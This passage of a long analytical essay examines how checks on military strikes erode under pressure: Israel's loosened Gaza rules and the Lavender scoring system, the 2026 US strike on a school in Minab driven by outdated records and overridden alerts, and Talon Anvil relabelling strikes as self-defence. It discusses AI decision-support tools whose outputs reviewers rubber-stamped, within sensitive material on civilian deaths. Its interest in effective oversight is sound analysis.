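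The 2021 figures don't quite support that, since the air force struck 136 targets a day in that war. By October 2023 it was striking more than 400 a day, so a division still producing 100 would have fallen behind by over 300 a day, though its output had probably grown by then. In early November the army said its targets centre had found about 1,200 new targets since the ground offensive began the week before, The Times of Israel reported. That is roughly 170 a day, well under half the number aircraft were hitting.

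Intelligence units in the field, or troops calling in strikes, probably supplied most of the targets. The army's April tally lists 32,000 targets struck from the air, but just over 3,600 that the centre had marked as potential threats during the war. The tally's wording is vague, and some of the 32,000 came from the old target bank, but these probably don't explain such a large gap.

A +972 Magazine source who had worked in the targets division compared it to a factory. Staff worked through a checklist with no time to look deeply into a target, and believed their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. Another source traced the drive for numbers to Israeli general Gadi Eizenkot's Dahiya Doctrine, which dates from the 2006 war in Lebanon. The doctrine calls for overwhelming force against civilian and government infrastructure, so that the population will press a guerrilla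 group to stop fighting. If that source is right, the army wanted long target lists for strategic reasons, whether or not it was short of targets.

### The orders of October 2023

The fullest account of what happened next is *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation. Its reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, most of them anonymously, including over 25 who had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. The reporters also saw dozens of military records and checked the text of the orders with officers familiar with those orders, so the orders are the best-supported part of the account.

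On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led attackers killed up to 1,200 people in southern Israel and took about 250 hostages. At 1 p.m. that day, hours after the attack, the army's leadership allowed mid-ranking officers to strike even the lowest-ranking fighters, who had never been a priority in earlier wars, and to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. The army sorts strikes into four levels of risk, which allow no civilian deaths, up to five, up to ten or up to 20, and the highest level now became the standard. In earlier wars, officers often had to conclude that no civilian would be hurt, and they could only rarely risk ten or more deaths. A senior officer told the reporters that the leadership believed Israel's existence was at stake and also feared an invasion from Lebanon.

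The same order made "roof knocks" optional. These are small projectiles that the air force drops on a building to warn the people inside, and officers said the army rarely used them after the order. In 2014 the army bombed the house of Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, after telephoning two of his neighbours and then knocking on the roof, and nobody died. On 10 October 2023 it bombed him without warning at his siblings' home. The strike killed him and 20 members of his family, including a two-month-old baby, according to a brother who survived. The army confirmed it had been aiming at a member of Islamic Jihad but gave no details. It had known who al-Najjar was for at least nine years, so a rushed identification does not explain these deaths.

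Dropping the warnings also undermined files that analysts had completed before the war. About half of the targets the army bombed in the first five days were what it calls power targets, such as high-rises and public buildings with some alleged link to an armed group. An officer who had worked on such files told +972 Magazine that analysts never worried about how many civilians a strike would harm, because the army would empty the building first. This took two or three hours of telephone calls and warning missiles, with a drone overhead to check that people were leaving. The files were sound only if the army did this before each strike. +972 found at least two cases in which the air force destroyed entire residential high-rises without warning, and it assumes that some of these towers were power targets. The army replied that it gave warnings in various ways, including more than 25,000 live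 telephone conversations, and gave individual warnings when circumstances allowed.

Late on 8 October the leadership issued another order, which allowed strikes in Gaza to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Officials told Kingsley this was a precaution to cap the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, said that mid-ranking officers might read it as a quota they had to reach.

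The officials have a point about the arithmetic. If every strike endangered the full allowance of 20 civilians, the cap would permit 25 strikes a day. At the announced pace of 537 targets a day, it would allow an average of less than one endangered civilian per target. An officer who treated the cap as a goal could have done harm, but there is no testimony that anyone did. The leadership removed the cap after two days, which may have mattered more because only the limit on each strike remained.

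### Pressure to find more targets

In earlier wars in Gaza, officers usually worked through a list of several hundred militants and places. This time the air force got through much of its list within days, 11 officers and officials told Kingsley. Elite units still had time to look for small numbers of senior leaders. Most other units, especially those attached to the infantry divisions preparing to invade, had very little time to locate tens of thousands of low-ranking fighters for a far longer list. Five officers said the army encouraged many of these units to propose a certain number of targets each day.

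An analyst with eight sound nominations and a daily number of ten has to find two more, and the damage comes from those two, which he would otherwise have left out. A senior intelligence officer called B. described the same problem to Abraham (2024) in *‘Lavender’*, a second investigation for +972. According to the article, the Lavender system rated nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. B. said that on a day when nobody rated high enough to attack, the army lowered the threshold because superiors were shouting at his unit for more targets. The system then began to propose police officers and civil defence workers. Another officer said that he had once added about 1,200 people, on his own initiative, to a system that tracked when targets went home, because the number of attacks had dropped. He later thought this was a serious decision for someone of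 his rank.

Ynet, an Israeli news site, repeats the words of an intelligence officer quoted in a Guardian report, who described much the same constant pressure for targets. The Guardian report was also about Lavender, and the officer may be one of Abraham's six sources, so the quote should not count as separate confirmation.

By one account, the pressure came from Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. The Israeli columnist Nahum Barnea reported that on 9 October the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, told Netanyahu that the army was bombing 1,500 targets a day. Netanyahu banged on the table and asked, "Why not 5,000?" When Halevi said the army lacked the intelligence for that, Netanyahu replied that he wasn't interested in targets and wanted houses taken down. *Netanyahu Demanded the IDF Bomb Homes Without Intelligence*, on the website Antiwar.com, summarizes the report in English. Barnea's sources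 are anonymous, and the figure of 1,500 doesn't match the army's announcements, which list 2,687 targets for the first five days combined. The army said it dropped 6,000 bombs in those days, or 1,200 a day, so Halevi may have been counting something closer to bombs. The air force never came near 5,000 targets a day. If the conversation took place, Halevi's answer that there were not enough checked targets was an argument for bombing less.

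### Twenty seconds and 37,000 people

Officers looking for low-ranking fighters started from databases of telephone numbers and home addresses, some of them out of date. According to Kingsley, they often used software to compare the location of a telephone with its owner's address. When the two roughly matched, the system recorded the owner's calls, and Arabic-speaking soldiers listened to work out whether they had found the right man.

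At least eight officers said the amount of proof needed to confirm someone as a militant depended on the unit. Some units confirmed a person only if they heard him talk about his part in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, it was enough for him to be on Lavender's list. The army denies that this was its policy and says superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

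Abraham's sources said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people picked by Lavender and found that it was right about their links to Hamas 90 percent of the time. The army then approved its general use. For junior militants, they said, the only remaining check on identity was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. One source, B., said that he listened for a male voice, spent 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day, adding nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". A separate check of collateral damage followed.

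B. said the system marked 37,000 people at its peak. Checking them all would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or about 6,170 hours at ten minutes each. Twenty reviewers working 12-hour shifts could finish the shorter checks in less than a day, but the longer ones would take them almost 26 days.

Even so, longer checks may have been possible. Kingsley reports that hundreds of intelligence officers were finding targets. If 300 of them had worked 12 hours a day on nothing else, they could have checked all 37,000 people for ten minutes each in less than two days, or for an hour each in about ten. In practice they had other work, and they needed fresh information before each strike. But by B.'s own figures, 72 checks of 20 seconds each took 24 minutes, so they can't have filled his day. He said the army had shortened the check after finding that the machine was usually right. Another officer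 defended that choice to Abraham, saying that a junior militant was not worth the manpower and that in war one accepts the margin of error. Both officers were describing a rule about how much checking a low-ranking target deserved, which someone had to decide on even though the volume of work made it attractive.

If the 90 percent accuracy held throughout, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly listed. Because the sample included only 300 people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 87 and 93 percent, which would mean roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people were wrongly listed. The changing threshold is a bigger problem, because the list was longest when the definition of a militant was loosest, and accuracy was presumably lowest then. These figures are not death counts, since nobody outside the army knows how many people on the list it attacked.

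The voice check could catch very few of these mistakes. B. said that most of them happened because a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. A soldier listening for a male voice would notice the mistake only if a woman had the phone.

B. criticized the system but also saw merit in it. He said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October. That is a reasonable argument for using a machine to help find targets, but it does not explain why nobody should look at the evidence afterwards.

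The IDF disputes nearly all of this. It told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, that analysts must independently verify every target, and that officers assess expected civilian harm for each strike, never by category. But its reply mostly describes what the army's directives require, while the officers describe what they did, so both accounts could be true.

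Outsiders cannot settle the matter. Human Rights Watch (2024) could not document when or where the army used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence institute, argues that the tools have served speed more than accuracy, but adds that outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to the systems. The 20-second figure comes from one officer describing his own work, and Kahn and colleagues doubt it. Kingsley's finding that checks varied from unit to unit rests on more people's accounts. It seems most likely that the army issued the directives it cites and some units ignored them, so B.'s practice may not have been typical.

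### Counting the people in a building

After confirming a target, officers had to estimate how many civilians a strike would kill. Kingsley reports that, at their most careful, they hacked the target's phone to hear who was with him, and could sometimes tell which way he was facing and how many floors he had climbed. They might also trace the phones of everyone known to have lived in the building before the war, which could take more than an hour. Seven officials and soldiers said officers often lacked the time or resources for such surveillance, especially for low-ranking fighters early in the war.

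They used a model instead. The army divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them a few city blocks in size, and compared phone and wi-fi use in each with pre-war levels to estimate how many residents had left. Officers then typically assumed that people had left a particular building at the same rate as the rest of its sector. If 16 people used to live in a house and four-fifths of the sector's residents had left, the model's estimate would be that about three people remained in the house.

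Sixteen members of the Malaka family lived in a house on the edge of Gaza City before the war. On 16 November 2023 the army hit the house, saying it was aiming at a tunnel. Most of the neighbourhood had fled by then, but dozens of relatives had moved in, and two surviving brothers counted 52 people inside and at least 42 dead. A telephone outage had begun several hours before the strike, so even the slow method of tracing the old residents' telephones might have made the house look empty.

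The estimates also became outdated. Eight officers said that hours often passed between the estimate and the strike because there were so many attacks. In mid-November the air force tried to kill a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad seven hours after anyone had last checked where he was. He had left, and the bomb killed two women. The air force was supposed to recheck such estimates but did not always do so.

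Five of the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine had said that the army knew in advance how many civilians might die in a strike on a private home, because the file included an estimate. Kingsley's account suggests that this estimate was often much less reliable than it looked. From November, senior American special operations officers warned the Israelis that the model was producing catastrophically inaccurate results, and in November and December analysts in Israel's air force asked for more drone surveillance. Little or nothing happened for at least several weeks. Reviews after strikes rarely tried to count the dead, so officers had almost no way to learn how wrong the estimates were. The army did not answer questions about the model, but said in general that its methods followed the law.

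Two officers told Kingsley that the air force was also short of guidance kits by November because it had used so many one-ton bombs, and that pilots had to drop less accurate unguided bombs instead. Three of Abraham's sources said that the army used only unguided bombs against junior militants, to save the expensive guided ones. The IDF says that most of its bombs are precision-guided, and that onboard computers make the others precise too.

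### Haste and policy in Gaza

Within hours of the attack, the leadership's orders raised the limit to 20 civilians, allowed strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters and made warnings optional. A shortage of vetted targets can't have been the reason, because the air force had hardly begun to use up its bank. The officer who explained the order cited the threat to Israel, and the army has acknowledged that it changed its rules of engagement after 7 October, in what it called an unprecedented conflict.

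Haste better explains what happened to the checks. Officers blamed volume for the missing hour-long traces and for the old estimates. It is hard to tell whether the 20-second check came from pressure or from a deliberate choice. B. said the army lowered the threshold on days without targets, when it needed more people to bomb. If he is right, that change comes closest to a pure effect of tempo.

Policy also created much of the haste. In earlier wars, according to Abraham's sources, the army marked only a few dozen senior operatives to be killed in their homes, and staff could check each case by hand. An order given on October 7 made every fighter eligible, and the list grew to tens of thousands. This is partly why some officers had no time to check junior militants later that month.

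The later months are a rough test of how much the rules depended on tempo. From mid-November to April the air force struck about 118 targets a day, close to the pace of 2014. If tempo alone had set the rules, they should have returned to roughly the old ones. They did tighten, and from 5 November officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians when attacking low-ranking fighters who posed no imminent threat. By late January they needed it for nearly all such deadly strikes. But mid-ranking officers could still approve most strikes that endangered ten people or fewer, and Kingsley found the rules still far looser than before the war. Ynet's *IDF: Hundreds of Gaza targets rejected to protect civilians and hostages* reported that during a later offensive the army said it had turned down hundreds of targets and strengthened its oversight. The army did not say how many targets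 had been nominated, so the share it refused is unknown.

The order of 5 November came while the bombing was still near its heaviest, at almost 15,000 munitions a month. The leadership could halve the limit on civilian deaths in a day by changing a number in an order. Restoring hour-long checks for every junior militant would also have meant finding tens of thousands of analyst hours or accepting fewer strikes.

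## How a required check gets bypassed

Israel's leadership rewrote its orders when it wanted to bomb Gaza faster, but a force can also stop following a rule without changing it. One way is a waiver, in which somebody skips or overrides the required check. Another is relabelling, in which somebody moves a case into a category with a lighter check, for example by recording a planned attack as self-defence.

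Waiving a check usually leaves the overridden warning in the system, where an investigator can find it, but a relabelled strike has a complete file for its new category, so the investigator has to ask whether it belonged there. The best evidence on waivers comes from the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, and the best evidence on relabelling comes from Talon Anvil, a US strike cell in Syria. Most of the witnesses in both cases are anonymous officials.

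### A naval building becomes a school

The United States began its war with Iran with a long list of targets, parts of which were very old. The American commander did not report that the list was mostly exhausted until July, more than four months into the war, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, stood next to a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, which was a lawful target. The school building had once been part of the base. Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, compared satellite images for CNN and found a single compound in 2013, but a fence and a separate school entrance by 2016. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) dates the wall to 2015 and notes a play area visible on Google Earth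 from 2017. The school also had a website, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. It was one of more than 30 schools of the same name for families close to the Guard or other state institutions, a union representative told AP (2026), but its pupils were still civilians. In December 2025, less than three months before the strike, a satellite image showed dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing.

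The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of possible targets, and each entry has an office responsible for updating it. The entry for this building still described it as part of the base, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike. An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool, but that tool was not linked to the target database, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times report, adds that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database.

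The Decoder also repeats a New York Times finding that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the wall and play area were already there. Newer images might not have helped unless somebody used them to check whether the label was still right.

On the morning of 28 February 2026, US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, created coordinates from the old entry. Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school at about 10:45, roughly an hour after the bombing of Iran began. The school had been calling parents to collect their children. Abdollah Karyanipak, whose sons, aged seven and eight, died in the attack, was waiting at the front door. He told The Washington Post that two more blasts followed the first within five or ten seconds.

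Just Security describes a slower sequence, in which the principal moved pupils to a prayer room after the first missile and the second hit that room. In that case, someone might have had time to look at the first impact and stop the remaining missiles. Karyanipak's account leaves no time for this, so the school could only have been saved before the launch.

The number of dead remains uncertain, and AP noted in July that there was still no final accounting. O'Connor gives 156 civilians, including 120 children. Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel (2026), in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, reported at least 165 dead. The Washington Post used an Iranian state media count of at least 175, while CNN used a state media count of 182, made up of 168 children and 14 teachers. Air Force Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them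 under 12. The figure of 168 refers to all the dead in one account and only the children in another, which may explain part of the spread.

### The warnings that commanders overrode

On 7 July 2026 CNN reported that the military's databases had contained warnings before the war that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, and that senior commanders had approved the strikes anyway. Three sources told CNN about the warnings. According to Common Dreams, a progressive American news site that summarized the report, officials received messages that the intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the platform on which staff develop targets. Two of CNN's sources said that commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency",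 in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

袁 (2026), summarizing the same report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, writes that Pentagon leaders kept pressing lower-ranking officers for targets in the last stage before the war and for weeks after it began. Analysts couldn't update every record, so they began with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that posed the most direct threat to American forces. Fixed sites were a lower priority, according to Harici, a Turkish news site. When the war began, the information on many low-priority targets was still out of date, in some cases by ten years.

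It was reasonable to update the records on launchers before those on fixed sites, because launchers can kill American troops and they move, which makes a week-old record of their position useless. But because fixed sites stay put, the strikes on them could have waited for the updates too. A commander with 1,000 targets and time to re-vet 600 can strike those 600 and leave the rest until later in the week. One person told The Washington Post that the US had identified the Minab building as a factory, which would still have been there to strike on the fourth day.

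The United States had chosen the date of the attack, and the check need not have been long. If comparing an old photograph with a new one takes half an hour, 1,000 targets take 500 hours, which is one 12-hour shift for about 42 analysts. Full vetting takes longer, but looking at the December photograph would have been a good first step. Delaying strikes once a war has started does have drawbacks, because sailors leave their base and commanders may want to hit everything at once to limit retaliation.

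The alerts flagged old records. Nobody has reported an alert that identified a target as a school, so commanders seem to have waived the check without knowing what it would have found. This is probably how checks are usually waived. If hundreds of files carried the same alert, it couldn't help an officer tell a school from a barracks, and an officer who took it seriously for one file would have had to do the same for all of them.

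There is also some doubt about how much of the check was compulsory. Just Security argues that American doctrine requires current target data and a review of all available intelligence, so officers may not simply accept the label in a database. CNN reported, according to Xinhua, that both of the military's target databases contained a notice that information on Iranian targets had to be updated before use. Referral to the intelligence agencies for formal vetting, however, is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a new campaign. It remains unclear whether CENTCOM requested this vetting. If it did not, commanders went without the optional vetting as well as overriding the required check.

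In March, before CNN's report, Just Security considered a war crimes case unlikely because no commander seemed to have known that the building was a school. It considered dereliction of duty, an offence in American military law, a better fit because a prosecutor would only need to show a known duty and a negligent failure to perform it. Warnings about the age of the data would strengthen a dereliction case, but they wouldn't prove that anybody knew about the children.

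The Defense Department has not answered CNN's account in substance. An official said only that the investigation was continuing.

### Old data, haste, staff cuts and AI

In September 2026, based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review, Bloomberg published the widest list of causes so far: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, repeats the list but names only AI as a cause in its headline. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a Ukrainian report, identifies the AI system as Maven, but it relies on the same Bloomberg investigation, so it is not independent confirmation.

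One way to weigh these causes is to remove each in turn and ask whether the school would still have been hit.

The building would probably have survived if the databases had been linked, because the analyst's 2019 note would have reached the people who chose targets. The main target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, although the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some of the American target data was already 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder. The bad entry explains why the building was on the list, but militaries re-vet targets because they expect records to age, so it doesn't explain why the building was still on the list on the day of the strike.

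Three people who know the American vetting process also told The Washington Post that older targets may not have received updated vetting, given the speed and scale of the operation. They were describing a likelihood, and some of them may also have talked to CNN. More time alone would not have been enough, because staff had reviewed the building during years of peace without correcting the record. Someone had to be assigned to use that time to compare the label with what was on the ground.

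Such people were scarce. Bloomberg's list includes cuts to the staff who worked on protecting civilians, but the shortage of targeting specialists goes back much further. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's Project Maven, called targeting a moribund career field, withered by two decades of counterterrorism. In 2017 he could barely find people for the work. He also said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. The shortage doesn't fully explain such a failure, because a command that knows it has too few checkers can plan fewer strikes for the first day.

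In March, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported for the news site Semafor that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the analysts who build target lists for missing changes in the satellite images and a school that a web search would have turned up. Albergotti argued that AI would be unlikely to make such an error. His sources said human reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but would have had little reason to doubt it without comparing new photographs with old ones. CNN's later report weakens that claim, because a database alert about old intelligence is a reason to doubt the target.

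Maven generated attack plans for American units in the Iran campaign, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The Washington Post reports that during the planning, Maven also suggested targets, issued their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

Accounts of what Claude did inside Maven differ more. Albergotti says it scanned and summarized documents. Futurism cites a New York Times report that Claude worked with Maven to "identify points of interest" for intelligence officers. The Decoder makes the strongest claim, that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These accounts could describe the same work, since a model that summarizes a file and puts it near the top of a list has in some sense suggested a target. Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment to The Washington Post.

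No published evidence shows that Claude or Maven chose the school, and the wrong label was older than either. A former senior defense official told the Post he would be surprised if the building had not already been on a target list, because the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades. Another person said staff had added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, but it is unclear whether the school was among them.

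AI may still have made the error more likely to kill people. When software cuts planning from weeks to hours, more old entries lead to strikes before anyone has reviewed them again. At a slower pace, the school might have stayed far down the list long enough for someone to notice it. Just Security also raises the possibility that Maven took in old labels without checking them and made them look better supported than they were. An analyst who sees a precise coordinate and a priority score may not realize that both are based on a ten-year-old label.

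Software could also have prevented the strike. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag odd cases for a person to examine. This check would have been cheap and might well have worked in Minab. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features, so they don't get them.

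Most likely, poor record-keeping put a school on the target list, a hurried waiver kept it there, and AI increased the number of listed targets that reached a launcher on the first day. Blaming "humans, not AI" is misleading because people decided how many targets to strike, how to use Maven and whether to heed the alerts.

### The missing report

Within days, the military had a good idea of what had gone wrong. Analysts assess the damage from a strike in up to three stages. Within a week they had completed the first two and concluded that the United States was responsible, according to Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. In the third stage, the DIA would normally review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. As of early July nobody had ordered it, an omission Cohen's sources called unprecedented for a strike of this importance.

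The sources and the Pentagon explain this differently. One source said the Pentagon was in "damage control" after a similar DIA assessment in 2025 contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had obliterated Iran's nuclear capabilities. The agency's director later lost his job. A US official replied that an independent investigation had replaced the third stage because the inquiry needed people outside CENTCOM and outside any agency involved in the strike. That is a good reason for an independent inquiry but a weaker one for doing without the DIA's analysis, and one source said both could have gone ahead at once.

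While its forces were still striking Iran, CENTCOM restricted what investigators had learned from interviews to a handful of officers. The people choosing the next targets from the same databases could not use that information.

The public has waited longer. Trump at first suggested that Iran had fired the missile. Lowell traced that claim to an early intelligence assessment that officials dismissed almost at once (*Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*). The general leading the independent investigation submitted a version of the report in April, according to members of Congress. In July, lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). An official told CNN that the delay came from failures that went back years and involved many layers. Trump said he didn't think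 there could be a conclusive report.

Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays an October Bloomberg story that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff the report would not be released until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months. On 26 November O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. Every account of the causes therefore depends on leaks, and the report could still change how much weight each cause deserves.

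### Calling an attack self-defence

A force that doesn't want to override a check can look for a category of strike that is exempt from it. The former military lawyer Cox explained that, under American practice, an attack in defence of troops needs no formal collateral damage estimate. This exemption is reasonable because soldiers under fire can't wait for a specialist to count the people in a building.

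In December 2021, Dave Philipps, Eric Schmitt and Mark Mazzetti of the New York Times described how Talon Anvil used that exemption. The cell chose targets for American aircraft in Syria between 2014 and 2019, working in three shifts around the clock. At times it had fewer than 20 people, but it played a large part in a campaign that launched 112,000 bombs and missiles at the Islamic State. Four current and former military officials said that relatively low-ranking commandos in the cell ordered most of the strikes.

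Offensive strikes needed slower approval, and people who had worked with the cell said it avoided the delay by claiming self-defence. The self-defence rules let American troops protect their Syrian allies as well as themselves, and allowed strikes on people who showed "hostile intent" as well as people who were shooting. A broad reading could include a car driving miles from any friendly soldier. In an earlier article, from November 2021, the Times quoted an Air Force officer who had reviewed strikes by Task Force 9, the special operations unit that ran Talon Anvil. He said that by late 2018 the task force was claiming self-defence for about 80 percent of the strikes it called in.

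That percentage shows how little of the bombing went through the fuller process. It doesn't prove abuse, since the allied Syrian forces were fighting on the ground and many of the strikes must have helped people in danger. Suppose that a cell makes 100 strikes in a week, that 30 are truly defensive, and that each of the other 70 needs four hours of approval work. The week's approvals take 280 hours. If the cell records 50 of the 70 as self-defence, approvals take only 80 hours. The cell has still followed the approval rule on paper, because every strike it recorded as offensive has full approval.

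Speed left less time to tell fighters from civilians. Lewis, who had seen the Pentagon's classified casualty data, told the Times that the civilian casualty rate in Syria was ten times that of similar operations he had tracked in Afghanistan, and had risen each year the cell operated. Fighting in crowded cities may explain some of the difference. One former member of the task force said the vast majority of the cell's strikes killed only enemy fighters, but its operators leaned towards striking and often acted on scant evidence. Some pilots refused to bomb targets the cell had chosen. Their refusals worked as a check, but only by accident, because no rule made pilots responsible for reviewing the evidence.

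The military defended the campaign and its use of the self-defence rules. General Stephen Townsend, who commanded the coalition at the height of the fighting, argued in *Foreign Policy* in 2017 that reports of civilian deaths were vastly inflated. After the Times described a March 2019 strike by Task Force 9 on a crowd at Baghuz, CENTCOM called the strike legitimate self-defence. It said the bombs had killed 16 fighters, four civilians and 60 others whose status was unclear, partly because women and children sometimes fought for the Islamic State. An Army review in 2022 found that the strike did not break the law of war or the rules of engagement.

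That finding addresses the charge that troops broke the rules, but strikes can be relabelled without anyone breaking them. If self-defence is defined broadly enough, a strike can meet the definition even though the offensive process would have stopped it. A reviewer who checks each file against its own category will pass all of them. A supervisor would have a better chance of catching the shift by tracking the share of strikes in each category and asking the reason for any increase, or by sampling self-defence claims and measuring how far each target was from the nearest friendly soldier.

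### How shortcuts become routine

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, gave a general account of this kind of drift in a 1997 paper on risk management. He described work as bounded by three limits, beyond which it becomes too expensive, too tiring or unsafe. Managers try to cut costs, staff look for easier ways to work, and both pressures move the work towards the safety limit. People notice cost and effort every day, but they often discover the safety limit only by crossing it. Several layers of protection can make this worse, because dropping one has no visible effect while the others hold. Before Minab, the analysts who kept the database, the officers who built the coordinates and the reviewers of the final days could each assume that somebody else had confirmed the site. In Talon Anvil's case, the pressure was to avoid delaying a strike, and the easier way was to claim self-defence.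 Rasmussen proposed making the limit visible to the people near it. The alerts on the Iranian target records did that, and by CNN's account the commanders went ahead, so a visible limit isn't enough if the person under pressure to deliver targets can also dismiss the warning.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how people can stop treating a warning as a warning. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven, after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed. Engineers had found damage to such seals on earlier flights. The design did not allow for any damage, but because the shuttles had returned safely, the engineers judged it acceptable and compared the next case with that new standard. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In 1985 NASA made the problem a formal bar to launching, then waived it for each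 flight that followed, including Challenger's last. On Vaughan's account, these were mostly conscientious people following procedures that included the waiver. Strikes on old target records could become normal in the same way, with less chance of correction. NASA recovered its boosters and could inspect the seals, whereas a bomb on the wrong building can look like a success from the air. Talon Anvil fits this pattern fairly well, since it made thousands of similar decisions over five years while the casualty rate kept rising. Minab is harder to place, because nobody has reported how often commanders had overridden the same alerts before. If they had done so for years without visible harm, Vaughan's explanation applies, but if it was new in February 2026, haste is enough to explain it.

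## Telling an effective review from a formal one

Before the Belgrade bombing, the file on the target went through three meetings, a database check and a collateral damage estimate. That was a formal review, one that the rules require and the records show. In an effective review, somebody can detect a wrong decision and stop it. The bombing exposed the difference, but an army would want to know before a strike which kind of review it has.

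### Four conditions and their signs

A reviewer can stop a mistake only if she has enough time, can see evidence other than the nomination itself, and can refuse without being penalized. She also needs to find out which of her past decisions were wrong, or she will keep making the same mistakes. In June 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Congress for a similar standard, under which the person approving has enough time and information for genuine judgement. An inspector can count something for each of these four conditions, but any of those counts can mislead.

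The inspector can measure how long reviewers spend on each case. The 20-second checks that one officer described in Gaza are a bad sign, but a short check can be the last step of a long process, and a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. The inspector can also check whether hard cases take longer than easy ones. A reviewer who spends four minutes each on an empty field and a house in a crowded street is probably following a routine.

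To check evidence, the inspector can count the sources a reviewer opens beyond the nomination, but copies can be mistaken for separate sources, as they were in the Belgrade database check. A photograph from last week and a land registry are two sources, while a target sheet and the database it was typed from are one. Software makes this harder to see, because a summary, a ranking and a pin on a map can all come from a single record. Matthew Fecteau, a US Army officer, defends AI-assisted targeting in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), but worries that reviewers will increasingly validate the model's logic instead of challenging it.

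The share of nominations a reviewer rejects is the usual sign of her authority, but it is easy to misread. Suppose she rejects two of 100 nominations. She may have caught every bad one if there were only two, but if there were 20, at least 18 of the 98 strikes that go ahead will hit the wrong target. The rate can also be low because analysts know she is strict and drop their weak cases before she sees them, or high because the nominations are terrible. An army could learn more by mixing in old nominations it knows to be wrong and counting how many she catches.

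It is harder to measure whether refusing carries a penalty. An inspector could look up what happened to people who refused and how often they were overruled, but some refusals never appear in the statistics. Houston Cantwell, a retired American general, recalled one in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* In 2010 he was flying escort for an Army convoy in Afghanistan when it came under fire from four directions in a town. The rules allowed him to bomb the buildings. He and his wingman held off because they feared killing the residents and because the fire wasn't destroying any vehicles. A gunship arrived 15 minutes later and took out the firing positions.

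The sign of effective feedback is the number of errors that staff find afterwards, but they find few if they don't look. On 1 April 2018 an American drone strike hit a truck near El Buur in Somalia. US Africa Command announced the next day that it had killed five terrorists and, by its own assessment, no civilians. A year later it admitted that the dead included a woman and a child, The Intercept (2019) reported. For some time those were the only two civilian casualties it acknowledged from hundreds of strikes and raids over more than a decade. Yet internal documents obtained by The Intercept (2020) show that the command had tracked seven reports of American and allied attacks in the first half of 2019 alone, which allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in total.

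The gap was also wide in the war against the Islamic State, where Airwars has tracked at least 8,198 civilian deaths from the US-led coalition's actions and the coalition has admitted 1,437 casualties. Some of the reports behind the higher figure may be wrong, but many of the coalition's admissions began with an Airwars referral, so the coalition's own reviews were missing cases.

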